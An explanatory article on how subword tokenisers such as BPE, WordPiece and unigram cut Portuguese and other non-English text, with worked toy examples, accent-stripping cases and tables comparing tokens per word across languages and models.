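# Subword tokenisation and cross-lingual transfer: what English-trained vocabularies do to Portuguese and other languages

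## Tokens, pretrained models and transfer between languages

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of a sentence, or a piece that has been blanked out. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single letter or a byte, the unit in which computers store text. A plain English letter takes one byte, while an accented letter such as *ã* takes two. The tokeniser can use only the tokens on a fixed list, called the vocabulary.

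Many widely used vocabularies were built mostly from English text. They have whole-word entries for common English words but far fewer for Portuguese ones, so they tend to split Portuguese words into several pieces. This matters most when people reuse a model. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, and much of the work in languages other than English starts from a model that someone else trained mainly on English. Using in one language what a model learned in another is called cross-lingual transfer. Portuguese is a good language for studying it because it has more than 200 million speakers, plenty of text and several models of its own for comparison.

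### From a sentence to numbers

*Study about the "universality" of a Byte-level Byte-Pair-Encoding tokenizer (BBPE)*, a notebook of July 2020, gives the tokens for the sentence *Gosto do queijo e vinho.* ("I like the cheese and wine.") under a vocabulary learned from the Portuguese Wikipedia. The vocabulary was built by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. The sentence becomes seven tokens: *G*, *osto*, *do*, *queijo*, *e*, *vinho* and the full stop. A space counts as part of the token that follows it, so *do* is "space, do". Even a Portuguese vocabulary splits *Gosto*, presumably because an encyclopaedia seldom starts a line with "I like".

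The tokeniser then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. The sentence becomes 39, 1120, 298, 22335, 258, 11001, 14, and the model receives only these seven numbers.

The numbers are only labels. For each one, the model looks up the token's embedding, a list of values learned in training. *Manacá-1B* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model of current design whose embeddings each have 2,048 values. With a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, the embedding table holds about 131 million values, between seven and eight per cent of the model's 1.72 billion.

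The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 24 in Manacá-1B. This kind of network is called a transformer, and each layer has two main parts. Attention adds information from other positions to the values at each position, so the values at *queijo* can come to reflect that somebody likes it. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the values at each position separately, using weights learned in training. After the last layer, a final step can turn the values at a position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

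Words are not a built-in unit in this system. The only sign that *G* and *osto* belong to the same word is the missing space before *osto*, and the model's layers have to join the two pieces.

### Why the vocabulary comes first

The embedding table has one row per token, so the vocabulary has to exist before training can start. In *Portuguese Named Entity Recognition using BERT-CRF*, Souza, Nogueira and Lotufo (2019) generated a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces from 200,000 Portuguese Wikipedia articles, then trained on a web corpus of 2.68 billion tokens.

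Changing the vocabulary after training damages the model. Larcher, Piau and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cabrita* that training pairs each token with its own embedding, and that a new tokeniser breaks this pairing. Row 298 of the embedding matrix still holds what the model learned about the old token 298, even if that number now stands for a different piece of text.

Menezes and colleagues discovered by accident how much tokenisation can affect a model's accuracy. Their tokeniser puts all text into lower case before splitting it into tokens. When they converted the finished model to another file format, the conversion dropped that step without warning, and the tokeniser encoded every capital letter as raw bytes, using tokens that had never occurred in training. On LAMBADA-PT, a Portuguese test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 45.3 to 25.0 per cent. The model's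 weights were the same in both runs, so the loss came entirely from tokenisation. Differences in tokenisation can therefore also affect comparisons between models.

### Why the pieces are smaller than words and larger than letters

Early neural translation systems used whole words as tokens, with vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. No word list is ever complete, because new names keep appearing and languages such as German form long compounds, including a single word for a sewage treatment plant. Verb forms add to the problem, since a regular Portuguese verb such as *gostar* has dozens of them, including *gosto*. Using single letters as tokens avoids incomplete vocabularies, but the sequence becomes several times longer and the model has to process every step.

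Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted BPE from data compression to get something in between. They counted what each way of cutting did to the German half of their training data:

| Unit | Length of the corpus in tokens | Different tokens | Unknown tokens in a test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 100 million | 1,750,000 | 1,079 |
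| Single characters | 550 million | 3,000 | 0 |
| BPE pieces | 112 million | 63,000 | 0 |

The BPE text is only 12 per cent longer than the text in whole words, and the vocabulary can encode everything in the test set. BERT, an English model that Google released in 2018, uses a related method, WordPiece, which splits each word by taking the longest matching piece from the left. According to *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of the subject, BPE did not really catch on in language modelling until subwords were tested in models such as GPT and BERT.

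A subword vocabulary can represent any text only if it contains every character or can fall back to bytes. *PTT5* (Carmo, Piau and colleagues, 2020) reports that the vocabulary of Google's T5 model was built from English, German, French and Romanian web pages, not Portuguese ones. *Lite Training Strategies for Portuguese-English and English-Portuguese Translation* (2020) shows that encoding *eu não como* ("I do not eat") with the T5 tokeniser and decoding it again replaced the *ã* with a question mark. Falling back to bytes avoids this loss but produces longer sequences, since a rare character may take two or three tokens.

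### Models that fill gaps and models that continue text

BERT is an encoder model. It is trained to predict hidden tokens in a passage, typically 15 per cent of them, from the text on both sides. It outputs a set of values for each position, which a small added component can use to decide, for instance, whether a word is a person's name. Encoders are poor at writing text.

GPT, Manacá-1B and the models behind today's chatbots are generative models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token from the tokens before it. T5 combines the two designs. Its encoder takes in a damaged sentence, and its decoder writes out the repaired one. Carmo and colleagues, who trained a Portuguese T5, give the example *Que … para … sobre o … PTT5!*, from which the model should produce *Que belo dia para aprendermos sobre o maravilhoso PTT5!* ("What a beautiful day for us to learn about the marvellous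 PTT5!"). They note that a T5 model, unlike a BERT model, can summarise and translate because it can generate text.

The difference affects how a model processes a word that has been split. An encoder processes *G* and *osto* together and can use each to interpret the other. A generative model computes its values for *G* without access to *osto*, and when it writes the word it must produce both pieces correctly and in order. Several of the most careful experiments on transfer used encoders, which are small and take little compute to train, so their results do not automatically apply to the generative models that most people now use.

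### Pretraining and the steps after it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it uses unlabelled text. Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task. According to *BERTugues*, which describes another Brazilian Portuguese BERT, pretraining a model like BERT needs billions of words and takes days or months, whereas fine-tuning takes minutes or hours. Souza and colleagues spent four days pretraining the smaller of their two models on a cloud machine. Their labelled data for finding names in text consisted of 129 documents.

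Continued pretraining is an intermediate option, in which a researcher trains a finished model further on unlabelled text, usually in a new language. Its main attraction is that it is cheaper than pretraining from scratch. Larcher and colleagues estimate that pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 cost nearly $200,000 in computing time, at a dollar an hour per processor. They instead took OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model pretrained on a trillion tokens of overwhelmingly English text, and trained it on 7 billion tokens of Portuguese. *ptt5-v2* (2024) describes a larger run, which started from Google's T5 models and made one complete pass over 524 gigabytes of Portuguese web text. In *Oolong*, Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) used only 15 million tokens, to simulate a language with little available text. The largest of these runs used thousands of times as much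 text as the smallest, so findings from small runs may not hold for large ones.

An English encoder can be applied to a Portuguese task in three ways. One such task is ASSIN 2, in which the model must decide whether one Portuguese sentence follows from another, and which has 6,500 labelled pairs for training. The most direct way is to fine-tune the English model on those pairs. The second is to continue pretraining it on Portuguese text before fine-tuning. The third, zero-shot transfer, uses no Portuguese labels. The model learns the task from labelled English pairs and is then tested on Portuguese. This is the hardest of the three for an English-only model, because no stage of its training deliberately included Portuguese, and people mostly use multilingual models for it, which are pretrained on many languages together.

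The label "monolingual" can also mislead, because a model described that way may have started from weights trained on other languages. Souza and colleagues started their larger Portuguese BERT from the weights of the English BERT, and their smaller one from those of the multilingual BERT. They then trained both on a great deal of Portuguese text, with a Portuguese vocabulary.

### What changes when the language changes

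When an English model receives Portuguese, Wu and colleagues observe, many things "change at once". Three of them matter most here.

On 600,000 words of Portuguese, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports 1.91 tokens per word with Meta's Llama 3.2 vocabulary and 1.51 with a Portuguese-centred vocabulary less than half its size. The number of extra tokens depends on both the vocabulary and the language, and newer vocabularies have reduced it for some languages. In the University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026), a request for a train ticket takes 13 tokens in English with both the GPT-4 and GPT-5 vocabularies, while the Spanish version takes 17 with GPT-4's and 13 with GPT-5's.

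Tokens can also change meaning between languages. English vocabularies contain *do*, but an English model's embedding for it reflects the English verb, while in the cheese sentence *do* means "of the". Other tokens hardly occur in English, so training leaves their embeddings close to their random starting values. *MonoByte* (Abonizio, de Souza and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about Spanish, which shares its alphabet with English but still contains many tokens that a model does not learn from English-only pretraining. Neither problem affects names, numerals and words such as *hotel*.

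Portuguese grammar also differs from English grammar. *Gosto* needs no pronoun because its ending means "I", *do* is masculine to agree with *queijo*, and red wine is *vinho tinto*, with the adjective after the noun. An English model has learned many structural patterns that do not depend on particular words, such as word order or the relation between a question and its answer. Only some of these fit Portuguese well.

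The tokeniser's split, the embedding of *osto* and the rarity of subjectless sentences in English all affect how a model reads the same few letters. The *-o* that means "I" is at the end of *osto*, a piece that also contains most of the stem, *gost-*. If an English model misreads the sentence, any of the three may be the cause, and the wrong answer would look the same in each case.

Comparing finished models does little to separate these causes. In the experiments of Souza and colleagues, the smaller Portuguese BERT scored 83.0 on finding names and the multilingual BERT 78.3 (on F1, a measure that combines missed names and false alarms). The Portuguese model had both a new vocabulary and billions of extra tokens of Portuguese, so the gain of nearly five points reflects their combined effect. Abonizio and colleagues find the same weakness across the field. Research groups mostly either compare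 public models that differ in tokeniser, corpus and amount of computing power, or train their own on so little text that the results are weak evidence about full-sized models, and they have drawn inconsistent conclusions. English web text also contains stray sentences in other languages, which may teach an "English" model some Portuguese.

*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and concludes that gaps between languages often shrink once researchers even out the segmentation, the encoding and the amount of text. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from how people build the models. It does not show how much of the remaining difficulty in Portuguese comes from any one factor.

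Researchers have found some ways round the problem. Wu and colleagues altered English, changing the word order, the embeddings or the tokeniser while holding the rest as steady as they could. Abonizio and colleagues pretrained ten models directly on bytes, without a learned vocabulary. Each model was trained on a single language, with the same settings and, for all but Bengali, the same quantity of text. Using bytes removes unequal splitting between languages by splitting every language as finely as possible.

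*On the ability of monolingual models to learn language-agnostic representations* (de Souza, Nogueira and Lotufo, 2021) tests whether pretraining in one language helps a model in another. The study took four BERT models, each pretrained on English, German, Portuguese or Vietnamese alone, and fine-tuned them on question answering and sentence inference in all four languages without changing their vocabularies. It compared them with a model that had no pretraining and with a model pretrained in the language of the task. In 23 of the 24 cases where the pretraining and task languages differed, the pretrained model beat the one without pretraining; the exception was the German model on Vietnamese inference. Pretraining in one language can therefore help in another, at least when the model has labelled examples in the new language to learn from. In all 24 cases, however, the model did worse than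 the one pretrained in the language of the task, and the experiment does not show how much of that shortfall came from the vocabulary splitting words into pieces.

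## How byte-pair encoding and WordPiece cut words from another language

Byte-pair encoding learns an ordered list of merges once, from a large sample of text. The tokeniser then applies the merges in that order to every text the model receives. If the sample was English, the list contains letter sequences that were common in English, and the tokeniser looks for those same sequences in Portuguese.

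### Learning the merges

Sennrich and colleagues start from a list of the distinct words in the training text, each with its frequency, and split every word into single letters followed by an end-of-word mark. The program then repeatedly counts all pairs of neighbouring pieces, weighting each word by its frequency, and joins the most frequent pair wherever it occurs to make a new token. Pairs never cross from one word into the next. The only setting is the number of merges, and the finished vocabulary holds the starting symbols plus one token per merge. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are 256 single bytes, 50,000 merges and one marker for the end of a document.

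We can do this by hand with a two-word corpus in which *action* occurs five times and *nation* four times. We leave out the end-of-word mark and break ties by choosing the pair that comes first in reading order.

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | *action* becomes | *nation* becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + i | 9 | a c ti o n | n a ti o n |
| 2 | ti + o | 9 | a c tio n | n a tio n |
| 3 | tio + n | 9 | a c tion | n a tion |
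| 4 | a + c | 5 | ac tion | n a tion |
| 5 | ac + tion | 5 | action | n a tion |
| 6 | n + a | 4 | action | na tion |
| 7 | na + tion | 4 | action | nation |

The ending *-tion* becomes a token before either whole word does, simply because it occurs nine times. After the seventh merge no pairs remain.

The tie rule changes the result. If ties go to the last pair instead, the merges are *on*, *ion*, *tion*, *ction*, *action*, *ation* and *nation*, with no *na*. The teaching code in Hugging Face's course page *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* breaks ties by taking the first pair it finds, while the company's widely used tokeniser library breaks them by internal numbering, so the two learn different vocabularies from the same text.

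Learning a new vocabulary takes little time. The 2020 notebook that the cheese sentence comes from built one the size of GPT-2's from 1.2 gigabytes of Portuguese Wikipedia in just over two minutes.

### Replaying the merges on a new word

To cut a new word, the tokeniser splits it into its smallest units and goes down the list, applying each merge wherever its pair occurs. With the toy list, *nation* becomes one token.

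The Portuguese word for "nation" is *nação*. A byte-level vocabulary starts from the 256 possible bytes instead of from letters. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, *n*, *a* and *o* take one byte each, *ç* is the pair 195, 167 and *ã* is the pair 195, 163. Of the merges *na*, *ac*, *ti*, *tio*, *tion* and *nation*, only *na* applies to *nação*. The merge *ac* doesn't apply because neither byte of *ç* is the byte for *c*. If no other merge applies, the five-letter word becomes six tokens: *na*, 195, 167, 195, 163, *o*.

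Four of the six tokens are parts of letters. Every accented letter in Portuguese begins with byte 195, so a model can infer little more from this token than that the letter is accented. If a generative model writes 161 instead of 163 after the second 195, the reader sees *á* instead of *ã*.

The order of the list also affects how a word is cut. *Nacional* ("national") has no accents, but the toy list merges *ac* before *na*. The first *a* becomes part of *ac*, so the *n* before it can no longer form *na*. The result is *n*, *ac*, *i*, *o*, *na*, *l*, where *na* appears only near the end of the word, even though the word also begins with those letters.

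A merge list also produces some tokens that are only intermediate steps towards longer ones. In the toy corpus, *tio* is a step towards *tion*, and by the end of learning every *tio* has become part of a longer token. In Portuguese, *tio* means "uncle". The toy tokeniser keeps the word whole as a single token, but that token would never have appeared in the training of a model on the toy corpus, so its embedding would be meaningless. Sennrich and colleagues noted the same possibility in their own data, where every *safeguar* had become part of *safeguard*. They found no such tokens in their test text, and proposed undoing merges if one appeared. However, their test text was in the same languages as their training text. Text in another language seems more likely to produce these tokens, because it combines letters differently.

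Adding some Portuguese to the sample does not necessarily help. If the toy corpus also contains *nação* three times, making up a quarter of its words, seven merges still produce the same seven tokens as before, and *nação* still takes six tokens. The only change is that the pair *n* + *a*, which now occurs seven times, moves up to fourth place. The pairs inside *ção* occur three times each, and every round merges an English pair instead. An eighth merge would join *na* to byte 195, the first half of *ç*. It takes twelve merges for *nação* to become one token.

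### WordPiece: a different way to learn and a different way to cut

Google developed WordPiece for speech recognition, and *Japanese and Korean voice search* introduced it in 2012. The original procedure starts from single characters and fits a small language model to the text as currently cut. It then combines two existing units into a new one, choosing the combination that most raises the text's likelihood, which is the probability the model gives it. These steps repeat until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often 200,000, or the gain becomes too small to matter.

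*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) gives two different goals for WordPiece. One is to maximise the language-model likelihood of the training data. The other is to choose a vocabulary of a given size that cuts the text into as few pieces as possible. The second is close to what BPE does, since joining a pair that occurs nine times removes nine tokens from the text, so joining the most frequent pair removes the most.

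Google never released the code that learns a WordPiece vocabulary, so later implementations rely on reconstruction. Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* gives a version that its writers call a "best guess". It scores each pair as

score(x, y) = count(xy) / (count(x) × count(y))

and joins the pair with the highest score. Dividing by the counts of the parts holds back pairs such as *un* + *able*, whose parts both occur in many other words, and favours parts that seldom occur apart.

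On the toy corpus, this produces very different merges. The pair *t* + *i* scores 9/81, or one ninth, because both letters are common. The pair *n* + *a* at the start of *nation* scores 4/16, or one quarter, and *a* + *c* at the start of *action* scores 5/25, or one fifth. These denominators are small because WordPiece counts a letter inside a word separately from the same letter at the start. The first seven merges are *na*, *ac*, *act*, *nat*, *acti*, *nati* and *actio*. The shared ending *-tion*, which BPE produced at once, never becomes a token.

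The reconstructed score measures how often two pieces occur together relative to how often each occurs, so it also differs from likelihood. Two letters that appear only once each in the corpus, side by side, get the highest possible score of 1, but joining them would hardly change the likelihood of the text.

In practice many WordPiece vocabularies come from neither procedure. Hugging Face's library learns them with BPE, because its developers are not sure of WordPiece's internals, and the Brazilian model BERTugues uses a vocabulary learned with that library. Souza and colleagues learned their Portuguese vocabulary with SentencePiece and then converted it. They split tokens that contained punctuation, removed the mark that SentencePiece puts at the start of a word, and added BERT's mark, *##*, to the front of every token that continues a word. For these models, "WordPiece" refers to the rule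 for cutting words into tokens.

That rule keeps the vocabulary and discards the merge history. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes two steps. The tokeniser first splits the text at spaces and punctuation. In each word, it then takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the beginning, cuts there, and repeats this on the rest. In the paper's example, *johanson* may become *johan*, *##son*.

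A tokeniser may have to read past the end of the longest match to find it. Song and colleagues give the example of a vocabulary containing *a*, *abcdx*, *##b*, *##c*, *##cdy* and *##dz*, and the input *abcdz*. The tokeniser reads as far as *abcd*, which could still become *abcdx*, but the next letter is *z*. The longest complete piece so far is *a*, so it cuts there and goes back to *b*. The result is *a*, *##b*, *##c*, *##dz*. Song and colleagues precomputed a table of shortcuts that lets the program continue without rereading any letters. This made tokenisation of general text 8.2 times as fast as with Hugging Face's library.

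Because the tokeniser always takes the longest piece, it can cut a word differently from the way the learning stage cut it. In a small example from Hugging Face, training leaves *hugs* as *hu* + *gs*, but the longest-match rule cuts it into *hug* + *s*. In *Joint Optimization for Greedy Longest-match Tokenization*, Singh, Mody and colleagues (2026) choose the vocabulary and the cuts together, requiring each word's cut during learning to match the one the longest-match rule will produce later. WordPiece's rule is still widely used, largely because it is fast.

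The rule can erase a foreign word entirely, because the tokeniser replaces the whole word with a single unknown token if at some point no piece in the vocabulary fits. With the toy vocabulary written in letters and the usual *##* marks, the tokeniser matches the *na* in *nação* but then reaches *ç*, which no token contains. It discards *na* as well, so the model receives no part of the word.

### Unigram segmentation

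T5 and several other models use Kudo's 2018 unigram method, which builds its vocabulary in the opposite direction. According to *Between words and characters*, it starts with far more candidate pieces than it needs, estimates a probability for each, and repeatedly drops the least probable until the vocabulary is small enough. It then cuts each word in the way that gives the highest product of piece probabilities. A rare long piece can therefore lose to two common short ones, which never happens under WordPiece's rule. The probabilities also make it possible to sample different cuts of the same word during training, which improved machine translation in Kudo's tests. People often confuse the unigram method with SentencePiece, which Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* presents alongside it. SentencePiece is a software package that offers both unigram and BPE, so the name "SentencePiece vocabulary"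 does not tell a reader how the vocabulary cuts Portuguese. The package treats the space as an ordinary character, which suits languages written without spaces.

### Letters outside the vocabulary

The toy vocabulary gives *nação* three different fates, depending on its starting symbols and on the cutting rule.

| Method | What the model receives for *nação* | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BPE starting from bytes | *na*, 195, 167, 195, 163, *o* | 6 |
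| BPE starting from letters | *na*, unknown, unknown, *o* | 4 |
| WordPiece | unknown | 1 |

Token count ranks these methods in the wrong order. WordPiece produces the shortest output because it replaces the whole word with an unknown token, while the byte-level version produces the longest and loses nothing. Any measure of fragmentation therefore has to treat unknown tokens separately.

*Lite Training Strategies for Portuguese-English and English-Portuguese Translation* shows that the T5 tokeniser, which loses the *ã* of *não* ("not"), also loses the *ã* of *indignação* ("indignation") but preserves *eu gosto de arroz* ("I like rice"). A reader can guess *indignação* from its stem, but the damage to *não* is more serious because a sentence without its negation means the opposite.

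A vocabulary made for Portuguese can have gaps as well. *LegalBERT Tokenizer* (Domingues, 2022) shows how BERTimbau, the Portuguese BERT of Souza and colleagues, tokenises a Brazilian court notice that cites *art 5º da Lei 11.419/2006* ("article 5 of Law 11,419/2006"). The tokeniser turns *5º* into the unknown token. The digit 5 is almost certainly in the vocabulary, but the tokeniser cannot match the ordinal sign *º* after it, so the longest-match rule discards both. The model's input then shows that the notice cites an article of the law, but not which one.

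Starting from bytes avoids all of this, which is why GPT-2 and many later models do it. Bytes also work with WordPiece. *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a version in Google's Tensor2Tensor software that writes any unfamiliar character as bytes, so it can encode every character. According to the notebook, applying a byte-level vocabulary to another language produces almost 70 per cent more tokens on average.

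### Accents removed before the cut

Some tokenisers change the text before they cut it. Google released English BERT in cased and uncased versions, and the uncased tokeniser lowercases text and removes accents. It separates each accented letter into a plain letter and a mark, then deletes the mark. The tilde and the cedilla count as marks, so *nação* becomes *nacao*.

Stripping accents helps here, because the toy vocabulary contains every letter of *nacao*. WordPiece now cuts the word into *na*, *##c*, *##a*, *##o* instead of replacing it with the unknown token. English text loses little, since its accents are mostly optional, as in *café*.

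Accents distinguish words in Portuguese, so removing them merges some words. *Avó* ("grandmother") and *avô* ("grandfather") both become *avo*. *País* ("country") and *pais* ("parents") also merge, as do *sabiá* (a thrush), *sábia* ("wise", of a woman) and *sabia* ("knew"). The most frequent case is probably *é* ("is") and *e* ("and"), two of the most common words in the language.

When a tokeniser strips accents, context often shows which word is meant. In *minha avó*, the feminine *minha* ("my") shows that the grandparent is the grandmother. But *avó e avô* ("grandmother and grandfather") becomes *avo e avo*, and nothing in the phrase distinguishes the two words. A generative model with such a tokeniser could not write *avó*.

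A larger vocabulary would not fix this, because normalisation removes the accents before the tokeniser looks anything up. Song and colleagues also treat normalisation as a separate step, and their algorithm takes text that has already been normalised. Removing accents is therefore a choice by the model's makers, not part of WordPiece. BERTimbau uses the same cutting rule but keeps accents, and its tokeniser leaves *Código* ("code") and *decisão* ("decision") in the court notice whole, with their accents.

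### Cuts that miss the join between stem and ending

Even with every letter in its vocabulary, a tokeniser can cut a word in an unhelpful place. A linguist would cut it where the stem meets the ending. *BERTugues* gives an example of a good cut, in which *conversaram* ("they talked") could become *conversa* and *##ram*, where *-ram* is the past-tense ending for "they". Domingues's output for the court notice shows how real tokenisers cut words. His own tokeniser learned its 52,000 tokens from documents of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court.

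| Word in the notice | Meaning there | BERTimbau | Domingues's legal tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| *autos* | case file | *auto* + *s* | whole |
| *fizer* | does (in "whoever does") | *fiz* + *er* | whole |
| *Judiciária* | judicial | *Judic* + *iária* | whole |
| *despacho* | court order | *despa* + *cho* | whole |
| *INTIMA* | notifies | *IN* + *TI* + *MA* | whole |
| *Cívil* | civil | *Cí* + *vil* | *Cív* + *il* |

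The cut in *autos* falls where a grammar book would put it, before the plural *-s*. In *Judiciária* the cut comes one letter before the suffix *-ária*. The pieces of *despacho*, *despa* and *cho*, mean nothing. *INTIMA* breaks into three pieces because a case-sensitive vocabulary has few entries for words in all capitals. Both tokenisers split *Cívil* because it is a misspelling of *civil* in the notice.

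These cuts come from a Portuguese vocabulary applied to Portuguese text, so a tokeniser can miss the boundary between stem and ending even in the language it was trained on. The same happens with English vocabularies on English text. *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?* (2025) compares automatic cuts with a reference list of English stems and endings. BPE cuts *attached* into *att* + *ached* and *animals* into *anim* + *als*, while a standard unigram tokeniser gets both right. BPE cuts *intended* correctly, but unigram cuts it into *int* + *ended*. Overall, 443 words came out right only under the standard unigram method and 68 only under BPE. BPE makes these errors because it joins pieces that frequently occur together. Pieces like *als* and *ached* can become tokens because of other words, and the order of the merges then determines where each word is cut.

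A vocabulary learned from another language cuts words into more pieces. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) compares how current models cut the Ukrainian word for "responsibility", transliterated here. Meta's Llama 3.3 produces four pieces (*vid*, *povid*, *al*, *nist*), which follow the word's structure fairly closely. The Chinese model Qwen3 produces nine (*v*, *i*, *d*, *pov*, *i*, *d*, *aln*, *i*, *st*), although its vocabulary is larger, at 151,000 tokens against 128,000. Ovcharov argues that the number of merges learned from Cyrillic text matters more than the total, which fits the toy corpus, where *nação* got no merge of its own. Portuguese words are split much less, into about 1.5 tokens each across six tokenisers, partly because Portuguese shares an alphabet and much vocabulary with English.

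BPE can also split some words more than others within a language. *Between words and characters* cites research on French and Italian, where speakers often form the feminine by adding letters to the masculine. These feminine forms are longer and rarer, and BPE splits them more often. Portuguese has the same pattern in pairs such as *professor* and *professora*.

It is less clear how much harm a misplaced cut does. Sennrich and colleagues argued for subwords because a translator can handle some words piece by piece, such as German compounds. They expected no benefit from pieces that carry no meaning separately, but found their models fairly robust to excessive splitting. *Between words and characters* calls the comparisons between linguistic and purely statistical cuts inconclusive. In one of them, by Bostrom and Durrett, unigram cuts matched real stems and endings better than BPE cuts did,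 and improved BERT-style models a little in English and a lot in Japanese. But most attempts to improve translation with automatically found stems and endings showed no reliable gain over BPE.

Better cuts also have a limit, because Portuguese verbs can change inside the stem. *Fizer* is a form of *fazer* ("to do"), but no way of cutting it produces the stem *faz-*. *Between words and characters* describes tools that rewrite words instead of cutting them, turning *ate* into *eat* plus a past-tense label. These tools depend on hand-made analyses of each language, and most researchers have preferred simpler methods. With those methods, a language model has to learn the connection between *fizer* and *fazer* from context.

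### The same effect in the other direction

A vocabulary built for Portuguese splits English words just as badly. *Lite Training Strategies for Portuguese-English and English-Portuguese Translation* gives the example *They like to drink coconut water*, which the English T5 vocabulary cuts into six tokens, one for each word, and the Portuguese T5 vocabulary cuts into thirteen. The two vocabularies have about the same number of entries, so the difference comes from the language of the text they were built from.

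A sentence of six everyday words exaggerates the contrast, because an English vocabulary holds such words whole. Larcher and colleagues counted tokens for a longer text, the first 7,400 words of a work on American constitutional law, in English and in Portuguese translation. GPT-2's vocabulary, from 2019, splits the English into 8,126 tokens and the Portuguese into 15,036, 85 per cent more. BERTimbau's, from 2020, splits the Portuguese into 10,057 tokens and the English into 13,725, 36 per cent more. One likely reason the increase is smaller for English is that English contains no letters that a Portuguese vocabulary lacks, whereas GPT-2 may have to build an accented letter out of bytes. Another is that the Portuguese web and Wikipedia contain many English names and titles, so a vocabulary learned from them includes some English.

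## How much Portuguese is fragmented, and how this is measured

Larcher and colleagues found an 85 per cent increase in tokens for Portuguese with GPT-2's vocabulary, but that figure is based on one text, one translator and a vocabulary from 2019. Later studies cover far more text and newer vocabularies, and they measure fragmentation in several ways that do not always give consistent results.

### Four measures on one sentence

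The sentence *Gosto do queijo e vinho.* has five words and 24 characters, counting the spaces and the full stop. The Portuguese Wikipedia vocabulary splits it into seven tokens, dividing *Gosto* into *G* and *osto* and keeping the full stop separate.

| Measure | Formula | For this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility | tokens ÷ words | 7 ÷ 5 = 1.40 |
| Proportion of words split | words cut into two or more tokens ÷ words | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 |
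| Characters per token | characters ÷ tokens | 24 ÷ 7 = 3.43 |
| Token ratio on parallel text | tokens in the Portuguese ÷ tokens in the English translation | 7 ÷ 7 = 1.00 |

The split words are *Gosto* and *vinho.*, which counts as split because a program that separates words at spaces leaves the full stop attached. For the token ratio, suppose the vocabulary also contains every word of *I like the cheese and wine.* as a single token. The English sentence then takes seven tokens, six for the words and one for the full stop.

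Fertility and the token ratio give different results for this pair of sentences. Both sentences take seven tokens, but the English one has a fertility of 7 ÷ 6, or 1.17, and the Portuguese figure is 20 per cent higher because *gosto* expresses what English says in two words. Comparing fertility between languages therefore exaggerates the gap when one language expresses more in each word, as Finnish does with its long chains of endings.

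Counting rules change the figures too. If the program discards punctuation, the fertility of the cheese sentence falls from 1.40 to 1.20, and only one word in five is split. *TokSuite* (2025) separates words with a different program for each language. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) splits words at spaces for alphabetic scripts but counts every character as a unit in Chinese and Thai. He warns that the results are most reliable for comparing tokenisers within one language.

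Fertility multiplied by characters per token gives characters per word, here 1.40 × 3.43 = 4.8. Characters per word does not depend on the tokeniser, so the result must be the same for every tokeniser when the text and the counting method are the same. This makes the product a useful check on published tables.

### Portuguese among 25 European languages

Ovcharov ran six tokenisers on the same short news texts in 25 European languages. He joined the texts into blocks of about 840 words and divided the number of tokens by the number of words between spaces. A selection of the results shows where Portuguese stands:

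| Language | Mean tokens per word | Lowest of six tokenisers | Highest of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| Spanish | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.61 |
| Portuguese | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.70 |
| German | 1.76 | 1.55 | 1.98 |
| Polish | 2.25 | 1.88 | 2.60 |
| Ukrainian | 2.66 | 2.16 | 3.62 |
| Greek | 3.09 | 2.29 | 5.73 |

Portuguese takes about 24 per cent more tokens per word than English, and even the best tokeniser for Portuguese does worse than the worst one for English. Still, only English, Spanish and French have lower averages. Ovcharov attributes the differences between languages solely to the tokenisers, since the texts are translations of each other. This slightly overstates the tokenisers' role, because the translations also differ in word count.

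The choice of tokeniser matters more in some languages than in others. The highest figure is 3 per cent above the lowest for English, 23 per cent for Portuguese, 68 per cent for Ukrainian and 150 per cent for Greek. As with the Ukrainian word for "responsibility", a larger vocabulary does not always produce fewer pieces. The table shows Ovcharov's splits of the word for "entrepreneurship" (transliterated here) and the average number of tokens for twelve Ukrainian legal terms.

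| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Pieces of the word | Mean tokens, twelve terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 256,000 | *pid*, *pryyem*, *nyctva* | 3.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 200,000 | *pid*, *pryyem*, *nyctva* | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | *p*, *id*, *pryyem*, *nyc*, *tva* | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 | 151,000 | *p*, *i*, *d*, *pry*, *ye*, *m*, *nyc*, *t*, *va* | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 128,000 | *pid*, *pryyem*, *nyctva* | 3.6 |
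| DeepSeek V3 | 128,000 | *p*, *id*, *pry*, *ye*, *m*, *nyc*, *t*, *va* | 5.4 |

Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 have vocabularies of the same size, but DeepSeek V3 uses 50% more tokens. Gemma 2's vocabulary is twice the size of Llama 3.3's, but Gemma 2 uses no fewer tokens.

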